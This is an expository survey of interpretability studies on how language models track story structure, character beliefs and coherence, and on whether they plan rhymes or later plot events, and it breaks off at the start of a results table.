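A text can have the style of a story without its structure. "Ruth shivered by the river. A dog barked. Tom dropped a coin in the dark" has names, actions and sensory detail, but its events don't lead to one another. An insurance form can have a story's structure without its style if it records that a flood took a boat and that the owner searched downstream and recovered it.

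Ratings for whole passages can't easily separate the two, because most narrative prose has both. Piper and Bagga trained a classifier on only the parts of speech in each passage, such as noun or verb, without the words or punctuation. From this stylistic information alone, it distinguished narrative from non-narrative passages with an F1 score of 0.87, even though they had trained it to ignore differences between genres. A feature could therefore correlate strongly with narrativity by responding to frequent pronouns and verbs, and ablating it could make a model write like a manual.

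In *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (2026), Zierstek, Batelic and colleagues at the company Pageshift Entertainment trained a model on about 6,000 public-domain books and searched for features related to writing. They kept six features or groups of features. The strongest is active in passages about danger and difficult choices. In passages where they tested it, it raised the odds of "conflict" over "peace" as the next word by a factor of about 4. The broadest group, which is active in explanatory paragraphs about a plot, favoured the expected word in only 53% of tests. All these tests compare two possible next words, so they leave open whether the features affect how a plot develops. A feature that makes "conflict" more likely may help set the tone of a passage without affecting whether anyone resolves the conflict.

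Story completion provides the best evidence that the features in the study by Liu and colleagues do more than set the style. Both endings are ordinary story sentences, so a preference for narrative style should rarely help a model choose between them. But the effect is moderate. After the ablation, Gemma still chose the right ending in 71.1% of cases and Llama in 77.9%, compared with 50% for guessing. The same ablation reduced agency in Llama's own stories to the level of its explanations. If story completion relied on these features as much as story writing does, one would expect its accuracy to drop much further. So the features seem to matter more for whether the model writes a story at all than for judging which events fit together.

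A more direct experiment would measure how much an early event helps a model predict a later one. Researchers could take a version of Ruth's story that ends "She walked downstream and found the boat in the reeds" and change one word in the second sentence, so that the flood carries away the *fence* instead of the boat. Both versions mention the boat in the first sentence, and their style is the same, but only in the original does finding the boat solve a problem. With L as the prediction loss on "found the boat in the reeds", the benefit of the earlier event is

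B = L(fence) − L(boat)

The researchers would measure B before and after ablating the narrative features. In this invented example, the features serve either structure or style:

| | L(fence) | L(boat) | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before ablation | 3.0 | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| After, if the features serve structure | 3.1 | 2.9 | 0.2 |
| After, if the features serve style | 3.5 | 2.7 | 0.8 |

If the features only help with style, the final words become harder to predict in both versions, and the earlier event helps prediction as much as before. If the features represent the connection between the loss and the recovery, the earlier event helps less.

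The experiment would need hundreds of such pairs with different objects and problems, each also written as an insurance form or a log entry. If the features represent structure, subtracting them should shrink the benefit in those versions too, even though the style is no longer narrative. The experiment would also need pairs of explanations in which an early fact makes a later word easier to predict, such as the fact that a pipe is copper and the word "green" when it later changes color. If the benefit shrank similarly there, it would mean that the features help the model use earlier text in general, not stories in particular. Subtracting random directions of the same length would show how much of the effect any equally large disturbance would cause.

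## Keeping characters and the story world consistent

Finding the boat in the reeds solves Ruth's problem only if it is still her boat and still missing. Such facts are harder to track when the story has more boats and more people. Suppose Ruth owns a green boat and Tom owns a red one, and Tom sells the green boat to a miller while Ruth is asleep.

To continue this story, a model first has to *bind* each boat to the right owner. The presence of the words "Ruth", "Tom", "green" and "red" isn't enough, because they would all appear even if the colours were swapped. After the sale, the model has to *update* the facts, because the green boat now belongs to the miller. It also has to track *who knows what*, since Ruth should wake up and walk to the mooring expecting to find her boat. If the miller launches the boat forty sentences later, the model has to *retrieve* its colour from the earlier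 text.

Meehan programmed TALE-SPIN to keep a record of what each character believed. Training a language model can produce something that partly serves the same purpose, without anyone programming it in.

### Looking up a fact by its place in the text

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) studies how the 80-layer chatbot version of Llama-3-70B answers questions about what characters believe. All the stories in the study follow the same pattern. In one, Bob and Carla work in a busy restaurant. Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The model has to say what Carla believes the cup contains.

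According to Prakash and colleagues, the model finds the answer in four steps:

1. *Numbering.* The hidden states at each name, container and drink come to include a marker for its order of appearance. Bob, the bottle and beer are each the first of their kind, and Carla, the cup and coffee are each the second.
2. *Binding.* Attention copies the markers for the character and the container to the position of the drink. The hidden state at "coffee" now carries the markers "second character", "second container" and "second drink".
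3. *First lookback.* The question mentions Carla and the cup, so "second character" and "second container" reach the last position of the prompt. They match the markers at "coffee", and attention brings back the marker "second drink", but not yet the word.
4. *Second lookback.* The marker "second drink" matches the position of "coffee" again, and this time attention brings back the word itself.

To find a match, an attention head computes a list of numbers q from the current position and a list k_j from each earlier position j. It then gives position j a weight proportional to exp(q·k_j / √d), where d is the length of each list. When q and k_j come from matching markers, q·k_j is large, so most of the information the head brings in comes from position j.

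To test the account, the researchers copied hidden states from one story into another. In the second story, Carla fills her cup with tea before Bob fills his bottle, so the answer to the same question is "tea", which is now the first drink. They copied the hidden state at the last position of this prompt into the same position in the original one. If the copied state contained the word "tea", the model should answer "tea". If it contained only the marker "first drink", the model should look up the first drink in the original story and answer "beer", which is wrong for both stories.

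When the researchers copied the state from a layer between 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", and when they copied it from a layer after 56, it answered "tea". The second lookback therefore seems to take place between layers 52 and 56. The answer "beer" is strong evidence for the markers, because a model that only carried the word forward would not be expected to give that answer.

Another lookback tracks whether one character can see another. When asked what Bob believes about the cup, the model should answer "coffee" if the prompt says he can observe Carla and "unknown" if it says he can't. Prakash and colleagues copied hidden states from a story where one character could observe the other to a story where he couldn't. Up to layer 23, copying the states at the sentence about who sees whom was enough to change the answer. After layer 31, copying the states at the question was enough.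 In between, the answer changed only when they copied both. This makes sense if a lookup takes place in those layers, since it needs matching markers at the sentence and the question.

Each experiment used 80 cases that the model already answered correctly, so the results don't explain its mistakes. The stories also never change the drink in a container. If Carla poured away the coffee and refilled the cup with tea, the markers for "second character" and "second container" would match both drinks. The model was answering questions rather than writing stories, but continuing "Carla picked up her cup and took a sip of" requires the same fact, so the model may well use the same lookup there.

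### Story pairs with one changed passage

A model can retrieve facts and still miss that two of them conflict. De Langis, Öncel and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian* with 25 pairs of short stories. Psychologists had written 18 pairs for research on human readers, and the team wrote seven more with help from Claude. The stories in each pair are identical except for one passage in the middle. In one pair, Mary orders a cheeseburger in both stories, but only the incoherent one establishes earlier that she is a vegetarian. Since the cheeseburger sentence is the same in both, any difference in how a model processes it must come from the earlier text.

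All six models found the sentence less likely in the incoherent version. De Langis and colleagues then trained probes to tell the two versions apart, using the hidden state either at the end of the contradicting sentence or at the end of the story. They also asked each model to rate the coherence of the stories from 1 to 7, with 30 variations of the prompt:

| Model | Probe at the sentence | Probe at the story's end | Rating, coherent | Rating, incoherent |
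|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85.0% | 66.7% | 6.26 | 6.03 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94.2% | 81.7% | 6.47 | 4.61 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 80.0% | 68.3% | 6.63 | 6.61 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 95.8% | 81.7% | 6.21 | 5.53 |
| Qwen3 8B (reasoning) | 84.2% | 62.5% | 6.17 | 5.00 |
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B (reasoning) | 85.0% | 60.0% | 6.17 | 5.97 |

Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The probes are much more accurate than that at the contradicting sentence, but by the end of the story their accuracy on the smaller models is close to 50%. With only 50 stories, guessing would score 60% or more about one time in ten.

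The ratings separate the versions poorly. De Langis and colleagues report the largest gap as 1.66 points, for Llama 3.1 70B, but the two averages in their table differ by 1.86. Four of the six models have a gap of less than one point. Asking for "true" or "false" instead of a number didn't help.

They also conclude that reasoning before the answer doesn't substantially improve the ratings. Their figures support this for the Llama models, but the gap is 1.18 points for Qwen3 8B and only 0.04 for Qwen2.5 7B. Qwen3 is also a newer model, so the improvement may not come from reasoning. Its reasoning was also sometimes wrong. In one story, it flagged a man who goes for walks and also does other workouts, which isn't a contradiction.

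The gap between probes and ratings doesn't necessarily mean that a model detects incoherence and fails to report it. De Langis and colleagues point out that the probes may have detected that the sentence was unexpected. A good plot twist is unexpected too. The probes were also trained on labelled examples and applied to the right part of the story, while the model had to find the problem in the whole story.

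### Settings and characters

In ten of the pairs, the contradiction concerns the setting, as when a man wears old faded jeans to a formal restaurant. In the other fifteen, a character acts against an established trait, as Mary does. Probes were generally more accurate on the setting pairs, and the contradicting sentence's perplexity (the exponential of the average prediction loss per token) rose more in those pairs. De Langis and colleagues suggest that a model can judge a setting using general knowledge of the world, but can learn what Mary eats only from the story.

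The perplexity evidence is weaker than it looks. On the original 18 pairs, Llama 3.1 70B's average perplexity rose from 6.3 to 11.7 for traits and from 16.0 to 31.3 for settings. The increase for settings is much larger in absolute terms, but both perplexities nearly doubled, so the prediction loss rose by about the same amount. For two of the six models, the proportional increase was larger for traits. The evidence for an asymmetry therefore comes mainly from the probes.

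The comparison with people is also limited. Human readers spent about as long on the critical sentence in both kinds of story (1,968 and 1,914 milliseconds), and the difference wasn't statistically significant. But these times don't show how much a contradiction slowed readers down in each kind. De Langis and colleagues didn't test that because the original reading study had too little data, so people could still show an asymmetry that this comparison didn't detect.

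### Two readings of the fading signal

De Langis and colleagues offer two explanations for why the probes do worse at the end of the story. The model may lose the signal as it processes further sentences. Or the signal may stay in the hidden states at the contradicting sentence, where attention can still reach it, without spreading to later positions.

The two readings predict different behavior from a model that samples the word "cheeseburger" while writing Mary's story. If the signal fades, the model's best chance to repair the story is right away, for example by adding that Mary gave up being a vegetarian last spring. A page later, its hidden states would no longer mark the meal as odd, and the story would probably continue without explaining it. If the signal stays in place, the model could still use the contradiction much later, for example as Mary's reason when a friend asks why she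 looked so guilty at lunch.

Either way, both facts remain in the text, so a model could compare them again. The question is whether it has to rediscover the conflict.

The lookback results make the second reading plausible, since the information about Carla's coffee stayed at the word "coffee" until a question required it. But those markers record which drink belongs to whom, not that two facts conflict. The weak ratings are evidence against the second reading, because a question about coherence should bring the signal forward. De Langis and colleagues see some support for the first reading in Llama 3.1 70B, which has the best ratings and also kept more of the signal to the end. But Qwen2.5 72B kept just as much, and the gap between its ratings was less than half the size of Llama's.

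A probe at the last word of a question about coherence could help show whether the signal has gone or attention can still retrieve it. The probe's accuracy should rise again there if attention retrieves the signal, and stay low if the signal has gone.

### Coherence illusions

An incoherent text can also seem coherent because a word in it matches the wrong earlier fact. Takmaz, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Misleads*, studied such coherence illusions in ten language models with up to 9 billion weights, using Dutch texts from experiments with human readers. In one text, Megan finds a bowl of fruit in a hotel lobby. The next morning she "again" eats an apple, which makes sense only if she ate one before. The sentence in between has four versions, listed here from the least to the most surprising apple:

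| What Megan ate | What she did not eat | Is "again" coherent? |
|---|---|---|
| a yellow apple | a green apple | yes |
| a yellow apple | a green pear | yes |
| a yellow pear | a green apple | no |
| a yellow pear | a green pear | no |

The measure is surprisal, the prediction loss for a single word, calculated here with base-2 logarithms. The third version produces the illusion, because Megan has never eaten an apple, but the mention of the one she left in the bowl makes "apple" less surprising than in the fourth version. People's eyes similarly move on faster when a wrong fact matches the word.

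In a second experiment, a manager eats a pear, her assistant eats an apple, and the manager "again" eats an apple. Mentioning the assistant's apple lowered the surprisal of the final "apple" here too, which is a failure to bind the food to the person who ate it. When a model is writing, lower surprisal means it is more likely to choose the word, so mentioning Tom's red boat could make the model slightly more likely to describe Ruth's boat as red.

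A simpler explanation is that language models give a higher probability to any word that has already appeared in the prompt, whatever it referred to. Takmaz and colleagues regard this tendency as closely related to the illusion. Their ablation results fit this explanation well. When they switched off 25 attention heads in a GPT-2 model trained on Dutch, the surprisal changed in the three versions with an apple in the middle sentence but hardly at all in the one without. These heads seem to find matching words whether or not the match is the right one.

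The model still had some information about the difference. A probe identified which of the four versions the model was processing 71.9% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The 71.9% is somewhat optimistic because it comes from whichever of the 40 training rounds did best on the test texts. Most of the probe's errors confused one of the coherent versions with the illusion.

### Plot holes in longer stories

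In longer stories, a contradiction may be pages away from the fact it violates. In *Finding Flawed Fictions*, Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov (2025) created such plot holes in old fairy tales and other short stories. They had a language model pick a fact from the first act and rewrite the story as if that fact were false, then joined the original first act to the rewritten later ones. For example, Ruth's boat might be green in the first act and red in the third. After people checked the results, 207 flawed stories remained, and the researchers added 207 intact ones.

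Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged 76% of these stories correctly, and they average 731 words. Nine students of English who judged 50 of the stories did equally well. On a second set averaging 2,703 words, Claude's accuracy fell to 56%, and the best model, OpenAI's o1, reached 61%. When the models also had to point to the contradicting sentences, o1 scored 0.53, while answering "no error" every time would have scored 0.51.

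Length matters partly because any two sentences might conflict. A story with n sentences has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, or 1,225 for 50 sentences and 19,900 for 200. Longer reasoning didn't help o3-mini, whose score for locating errors in the shorter stories fell from 0.52 to 0.47 when it wrote over 5,000 tokens of reasoning instead of fewer than 1,000. When people made mistakes, they mostly overlooked details, while models raised false alarms, for example by treating a character's bluff or a magical event in a fairy tale as a contradiction.

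All these models date from early 2025 or earlier, so current chatbots may do much better. The accuracy of the model judges in *When Stories Evolve* suggests some progress, but that study used different stories and a majority vote.

### Noticing a contradiction and avoiding one

Finding a plot hole in a text is a different task from avoiding one while writing. To avoid a contradiction, a model only has to give the contradicting words a low probability, for whatever reason. To report one, it also has to distinguish the contradiction from other unlikely events and still have access to that information when someone asks. For example, Qwen2.5 7B gave the contradicting sentences in the story about Mary a lower probability but rated the stories almost the same.

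A model that is good at avoiding contradictions will still write some, because it draws its tokens at random. If a story has 20 places where the model could contradict itself, with a probability of 1% at each, the chance of at least one contradiction is 1 − 0.99^20, or 18%. With 200 such places, it is 87%.

Ahuja and colleagues also tested models' writing by having them retell classic tales in a modern setting. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to look for plot holes, with a second pass to check its findings. It flagged 14% of the originals and between 27% and 53% of the retellings, depending on the model that wrote them. In some retellings, a horse still talked to its owner and nobody in the modern world found this strange. Summaries had problems too. One left out that a dragon's brothers had woken it, so the dragon went straight from a year-long sleep to chasing a prince. The detector makes many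 mistakes, so the increase is more informative than the exact rates.

In *Lost in Stories*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave models 2,000 prompts for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words and used o4-mini to search the results for contradictions. It flagged 0.113 contradictions per 10,000 words for GPT-5, 0.305 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.520 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Errors about facts and time were the most common.

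These rates seem remarkably low, probably in part because the checker misses many errors. In a separate test, it found only 55% of 1,000 planted errors. It also reported 72 contradictions that nobody had planted, or 0.36 per story, which is four times the total rate it reported for GPT-5's stories. Some of the 72 may have been real errors, but at such low rates even a few false alarms would matter. Human experts wouldn't have been a better standard, since they found less than a fifth of the planted errors.

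The data on where errors occur may be more reliable than the data on how many there are. In stories by several models, the original fact typically appeared 15% to 30% of the way through and the contradiction at 40% to 60%. The average gap between the two was 31% of the story's length for geography but only 4.7% for narrative perspective. This suggests that long-distance retrieval is a problem for places and dates but not for perspective.

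Li and colleagues also measured the entropy of the next-token probabilities (H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i) in two Qwen3 models. Entropy is higher when the probability is spread over more options. In passages with errors, it was 12% higher than in the text as a whole for one model and 19% higher for the other. They conclude that the models don't err "unknowingly". But contradictions tend to occur in names, numbers and places, which are harder to predict than most words even when they are right. A comparison with correct names and numbers in the same stories would be more convincing.

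In *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, Wan and Chen (2026) tested the newest models in these studies, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and used a different judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. In stories of about 10,000 words that the models wrote in one go, the judge found 7.96 contradictions per 10,000 words for Luna and 9.29 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Luna's rate is about 70 times the rate Li and colleagues reported for GPT-5. A newer model is unlikely to be that much worse, so the two judges must count contradictions very differently, and we can't measure progress by comparing the two studies.

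Wan and Chen's main aim was to reduce contradictions. Their system writes a story chapter by chapter and keeps a written record of each character's current situation, past events and promises the plot still has to keep. The model updates the record after every chapter. It doesn't see the earlier chapters in its prompt, but it can search or reread them. With stories of 20,000 words by DeepSeek, they removed each kind of memory in turn:

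| Version | Contradictions per 10,000 words |
|---|---|
| Full system | 8.35 |
| Without the record | 9.40 |
| Without searching, rereading or corrections | 9.79 |
| Only a summary, rewritten after each chapter | 10.92 |

Without the record, the model searched and reread much more often but still made more errors, especially timeline errors and unfinished plot threads. When it couldn't access the earlier chapters, it made more errors in details that depend on exact wording. The full system's benefit also depends on the story's length. With Luna, a plain summary did as well as the full system at 10,000 words, but at 100,000 words the summary led to 9.37 contradictions per 10,000 words, compared with 7.22 for the full system.

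## Preparing for a particular later word

The memory in Wan and Chen's system records what a story has already established. It is harder to tell whether a network also prepares for words it hasn't written yet, because there are hundreds of ways to write that Ruth has found her boat. A rhyming couplet is easier to study because the last word of the first line leaves only a few candidates for the last word of the second, so researchers know which words to look for and where they should appear.

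A model could improvise the second line and look for a rhyme only when it reaches the last word, or it could choose a rhyme before starting the line and write towards it.

### Rabbit, habit and green

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small chatbot Anthropic released in 2024, writes couplets. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers had expected the model to improvise, according to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025).

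The researchers used a cross-layer transcoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder and approximates the work of a model's neurons, in this case with 30 million features. They traced back from "rabbit" to the features that had made the word likely. Features for the sound of "grab it" had activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model wrote any of the second line.

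When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, Claude wrote a line that ended in "habit". When they injected a feature for "green", the line ended in "green" and no longer rhymed. They also tried suppressing both rhymes and injecting "green" at different tokens, one at a time, and this affected the final word only when they did it at the line break.

The planned word also influenced the words before it. The "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons, which made "like" more probable. Suppressing the "rabbit" features led to a transition that suited "habit" instead. In another poem, whose first line ends in "light", Claude's second line was "Illuminating the peaceful night". Injecting "green" changed it to "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which differs from the first word on.

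In a test on 25 randomly chosen poems, Claude ended the line with the injected word 70% of the time. One of the published successes for "rabbit" ends in "hare", so the feature may represent the animal more than the word.

This is strong evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku can prepare a rhyme and write towards it, but it doesn't show how often the model does so. The researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems, either because the transcoder missed some or because the model doesn't always plan. They also chose their case studies from the prompts where the method gave them satisfying insight, which were only about a quarter of those they tried.

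### Two conditions for latent planning

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, turned this kind of evidence into a definition. A model engages in latent planning if it has an internal representation of a later word or concept that meets two conditions:

1. *Forward planning.* The representation causes the model to produce that word or concept at a later position, beyond the next token.
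2. *Backward planning.* The representation also causes the model to write a context in which the word or concept fits.

Decoding a future word with a probe isn't enough to show that a model is planning. If a model always counts 0, 2, 4, 6, a probe can predict its later tokens, but counting this way doesn't require a plan. It also isn't enough for a representation of the future word to cause the model to write it later. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a representation of Austin at the word "Texas" may do this, but the model would write "is" whatever the capital was, so the representation probably doesn't shape the word in between.

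The opening "Someone who handles financial records is" provides a simple test of both conditions. The next word should be "an" only because "accountant" should follow it. In Qwen-3 14B, a model with 14 billion weights, Hanna and Ameisen found features for "accountant" that were active at "is". These activated other features that promote "an".

To test whether the model relied on these features, the researchers set them to zero in examples like this one that the model had completed correctly. This made "an" less probable. In examples where the model had wrongly preferred "a", multiplying the features by five made "an" much more probable. Multiplying random features didn't help. Neither intervention had much effect when the right answer was "a", probably because "a" is the usual choice and needs no preparation.

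Hanna and Ameisen found evidence against two simpler explanations. One is that the "accountant" features promote "an" directly, without going through other features. But boosting the "accountant" features had a much weaker effect when they held all other features fixed. The other is that the model treats "an accountant" as a single unit. But they found similar features for sentences such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there is 1", where the choice between "is" and "are" depends on the number, and a model is unlikely to treat "is 1" as a unit.

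### Qwen-3 from 0.6 to 14 billion weights

Hanna and Ameisen tested five sizes of Qwen-3. All of them chose "a" in more than 80% of the cases that required it, but only the 14B model did equally well with "an". The 0.6B and 1.7B models always chose "a", and the 4B and 8B models were in between. Failure to compute the later word can't fully explain these errors, since models smaller than 14B could compute that one dog was left and still write "there are 1 dog". The 4B and 8B models did have features for the later word, but far fewer of these features were active when the models failed than when they succeeded.

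Even in the successful cases, the models looked only two tokens ahead. To test longer distances, Hanna and Ameisen had the models complete 985 couplets. The 14B model produced an exact rhyme about 60% of the time, but it mostly seemed to start the second line without a plan. Near the end of that line, features that detect an approaching line ending made the model attend back to the end of the first line and retrieve the sound it had to match.

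They then suppressed the features for this sound at the end of the first line and boosted those for a different sound. The larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, so the first condition held. To test the second, they removed the last word from both the line a model had written under this steering and its original line. They then had the model complete each line while still steering it towards the new rhyme. It produced that rhyme about equally often for both lines, so the words it had written under steering didn't seem to prepare for the rhyme.

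In a small minority of couplets, the larger models had features for a specific word before a short phrase such as "in the night". Hanna and Ameisen used these features to steer the continuations of 100 texts from TinyStories. The steered word often appeared, and the larger models were more likely to write a suitable phrase around it, such as "had a recurring dream". But few continuations contained the word, stayed coherent and adapted the words around it. They conclude that planning several tokens ahead is rare even in the 14B model.

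They suggest that models learn to plan only after they have exhausted simpler ways of reducing the prediction loss. Teacher forcing may also discourage planning, because training always supplies the correct "an" before the model has to predict "accountant". Reinforcement learning on a model's own text may encourage planning more, because the model has to continue from any wrong article it writes.

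### Planning everywhere, or at one line break

Two other studies seem to disagree about how common planning is. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, tested 23 models and described implicit planning as a universal mechanism, present in models with as few as 1 billion weights. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested models from three families, with up to 70 billion weights. They could decode the upcoming rhyme at the line break in all three families, but only Gemma-3-27B relied on that information when it wrote the line.

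Both studies changed hidden states at the end of the first line. Maar and colleagues used steering, with the difference between the average hidden states for two rhymes, such as "sick" and "pain", as the direction. They added it at a single token, either the last word of the line or the line break. Ma and Rui used activation patching at the same two tokens, which means copying in hidden states from a matching prompt, as Prakash and colleagues did with their stories. For example, the first line might end in "fright" in one prompt and "fear" in the other. The next table shows how often some of their models switched to the new rhyme when they replaced the states in all layers:

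| Model | At the last word | At the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3 1B | 37% | 1% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3 1B | 59% | 2% |
| Llama-3 70B | 75% | 2% |

The measurements are compatible. Maar and colleagues could steer every model at the last word, but steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma3 27B and Gemma2 9B. Ma and Rui didn't test Gemma2 9B. They also repeated their experiment with steering and saw the same pattern in the largest model of each family.

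Maar and colleagues take successful steering at the last word of the first line as evidence of forward planning. But a model that chooses a rhyme only when it needs one would respond in the same way. If it then uses the state stored at "fright", and that state has been replaced with the one for "fear", it will rhyme with "fear". Ma and Rui use a stricter standard, which is that the model must rely on the line break, since that isn't itself the word to rhyme with. Still, this doesn't prove that the model plans, because it could copy the sound to the line break and not use it until the end of the next line.

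The words in between are therefore better evidence. Maar and colleagues took the second lines that each model had written, removed the last word and had the model fill it in again without seeing the first line. For example, they tested whether a model that had written "And stood for years, enduring every" after a line ending in "brick" would still choose "trick". All the models chose a word from the original rhyme family more often than chance. Lines written under steering led to the new rhyme about as often as ordinary lines led to theirs.

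The tests differ in sensitivity, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the negative result for Qwen-3. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering the model while it completed the line, so the steering may have produced the rhyme regardless of the preceding words. In the test by Maar and colleagues, only the words of the second line could indicate the rhyme, so the test could detect weaker preparation.

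However, their steering vectors may carry meaning as well as sound. Lines ending in "night" and "light" may share a subject, so steering towards them could make a model write about golden things. Such a line is likely to end in "light" anyway. Ma and Rui's prompts would help separate sound from meaning, because "fright" and "fear" mean nearly the same thing. Researchers could patch one into the other and check whether the new line leads to the new rhyme without the first line.

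The results for "a" and "an" also conflict less than they appear to. Maar and colleagues steered models at the end of a question, for example from the answer "heart" to "eye", and the choice of article shifted in all 23 models. Hanna and Ameisen counted only whether the right article was the most probable one. Steering can make a model write "an" more often even if "a" remains more probable.

A third study, Jacopin's *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026), fits the same pattern. Jacopin tried to reproduce the result for Claude in open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion weights. In one set of trials, Jacopin injected a rhyme word at the line break. It became the *first* word of the new line in 703 of 720 samples and left the rhyme unchanged. Jacopin also replaced the entire hidden state at the line break with one from a poem with a different rhyme. This produced that rhyme in only 11 of 1,260 lines,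 compared with 4 without the replacement. Jacopin thinks these findings limit where Claude's result applies but don't refute it. That seems right, since small models mostly get the rhyme from the last word.

### Deliberate preparation and incidental usefulness

A hidden state can help with later words even if training never rewarded the network for preparing them. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, distinguish *pre-caching* from *breadcrumbs*. In pre-caching, the network computes something that is of no use for the next token but may help later. Breadcrumbs are results that help with the next token and also happen to help later. A representation that the flood is taking Ruth's boat is a breadcrumb, because it helps the model predict "away" now and "found" later. If the model also works out where the current would carry a boat, although the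 next word doesn't depend on that, it is pre-caching.

Ordinary training can produce both. If θ_i stands for the weights as the network uses them at position i, and L_j for the prediction loss at position j, training adjusts the weights according to

Σ_i Σ_(j≥i) ∂L_j / ∂θ_i

The terms with j > i reward a computation at one position for lowering the loss at a later one. Wu and colleagues removed these terms in a method they call *myopic training*. A myopic model can still read its earlier hidden states, but training doesn't reward it for putting anything there for later use. The further its performance falls below an ordinary model's, the more pre-caching matters.

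They first checked that a network can learn pre-caching if a task demands it. A small transformer received a series of random numbers and sometimes had to apply a complicated function to each of the last ten and output the sum. This is much easier if it computes the function for each number as it arrives. With ordinary training, the loss was below 0.1 in all versions of the task. With myopic training, it was between 0.97 and 1.26, where 1.26 is the loss of a model that always answers zero.

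The difference was much smaller for ordinary text. A GPT-2 model had a prediction loss of 3.28 after ordinary training and 3.40 after myopic training. A version that couldn't use earlier tokens had a loss of 5.33. The myopic model therefore kept (5.33 − 3.40) / (5.33 − 3.28), or about 94%, of the benefit of using earlier tokens, so at this size nearly all of that benefit came from breadcrumbs.

These texts were only 64 tokens long, which leaves little room for preparation to help. Wu and colleagues also found that pre-caching mattered more in larger models, up to 2.8 billion weights. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that the task also matters. In one artificial task, a model's early computation carried less information about tokens the further ahead they were, but the amount stayed high in another task that rewards working backwards from the goal.

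A model can pre-cache without latent planning, and it can plan without pre-caching. The "accountant" features meet both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions for latent planning, but they aren't pre-caching, because they help choose "an" immediately. A model that stores a rhyme at the line break and uses it only for the last word is pre-caching without backward planning. Claude's "rabbit" features may be both, since they influence "like" and "rabbit" but are probably of little use for the first word, "His". This is only a guess, because Lindsey and colleagues had no myopic version of Claude for comparison.

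### From a rhyme to a plot

Evidence that a model prepares a rhyme is only weak evidence that it prepares a plot, partly because a rhyme is a single word. Researchers can look for "rabbit" features and suppress them, but no single word corresponds to Ruth getting her boat back. She might find it in the reeds, or the miller might return it, and the two endings may share hardly any wording.

The distance is also much shorter in Ma and Rui's couplets, where the rhyme came about eight tokens after the line break, than in a story, where a flood and the recovery of a boat can be thousands of tokens apart. Ma and Rui also trained probes on ordinary text, and eight tokens ahead these predicted the later token no better than word frequencies did. The strong signal in couplets therefore seems to be a response to the demands of rhyme.

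Improvising is also harder in a couplet than in a story. The first line fixes the sound, which stays in the text for the model to refer to, and the rhyme has to come at the end of the next line. The opening of Ruth's story allows many endings and leaves plenty of room to fix mistakes. If the model mistakenly sends her upstream, a ferryman can tell her in the next paragraph that someone has towed the boat up to the mill. A model can therefore write an acceptable plot without choosing the ending early.

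For the same reasons, Qwen-3's limited planning in couplets doesn't mean it can't prepare for a plot. A model could favor a sad ending from the first paragraph without having chosen any of the ending's words.

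## Anticipating events not yet written

Two stories rarely describe the same plot event in the same words, so researchers can't look for a particular word as they can with a rhyme. Jung and colleagues therefore tested whether the hidden states at one point in a story carry information about the kind of event that comes next and the kinds that follow it.

They gave four chatbots with 24 to 32 billion weights (versions of OLMo, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral) the prompt "Write a long story" until they had 500 stories from each. Another model, GPT-6 Sol, picked out the main events in all 2,000 stories and gave each event one or more of three labels:

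- *Internal.* A character learns, decides or comes to feel something.
- *Social.* A relationship, a role or someone's standing changes.
- *World.* Something changes outside people's minds and relationships, such as where an object is or whether someone is injured.

The flood that takes Ruth's boat is a world event. If Ruth discovers that Tom has sold the boat and stops speaking to him, that event is both internal and social. The labels don't depend on a story's subject matter, so they apply equally well to any plot.

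GPT-6 Sol found 23,355 events, about twelve per story. It labelled 58.1% as world events, 54.5% as internal and 25.8% as social. Three people checked its work on 30 of OLMo's stories, and a majority accepted 91.9% of its main events. For events that all three accepted, agreement with the majority on labels (kappa) ranged from 0.63 for internal to 0.85 for world. But the majority also accepted 28.6% of the borderline passages that GPT-6 Sol had left out, so what counts as a main event is partly a matter of judgment.

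### Predicting the next event and later ones

At the end of each event, Jung and colleagues recorded the hidden state and trained probes to predict the labels of the next event, the one after that, and so on. They scored the probes by average precision (AP), which measures how well a probe ranks the cases it should pick out:

AP = (1/m) Σ_k precision(k)

Here m is the number of cases that really have the label, and the sum runs over the ranks k at which they appear. Precision(k) is the share of the top k cases that have the label.

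Suppose a probe ranks five event ends by how likely the next event is to be social, and the next event is social for those ranked first and third. Precision is 1/1 at the first rank and 2/3 at the third, so AP is (1 + 2/3) / 2, or 0.83. A perfect ranking would have an AP of 1, and a probe that gave all five the same score would have an AP equal to the base rate, 2/5 or 0.40.

The next table gives the AP for the next event, averaged over the three labels. Two of the columns show predictors that did not use the hidden states. One used only the number of sentences and tokens the model had written so far. The other used a list of 3,072 numbers that a separate network produced from the story so far. Jung and colleagues computed this list both for the whole text at once and as an average over its parts, and the table shows whichever version did better.

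| Model | Base rate | Length only | Text only | Hidden states | Lead over text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
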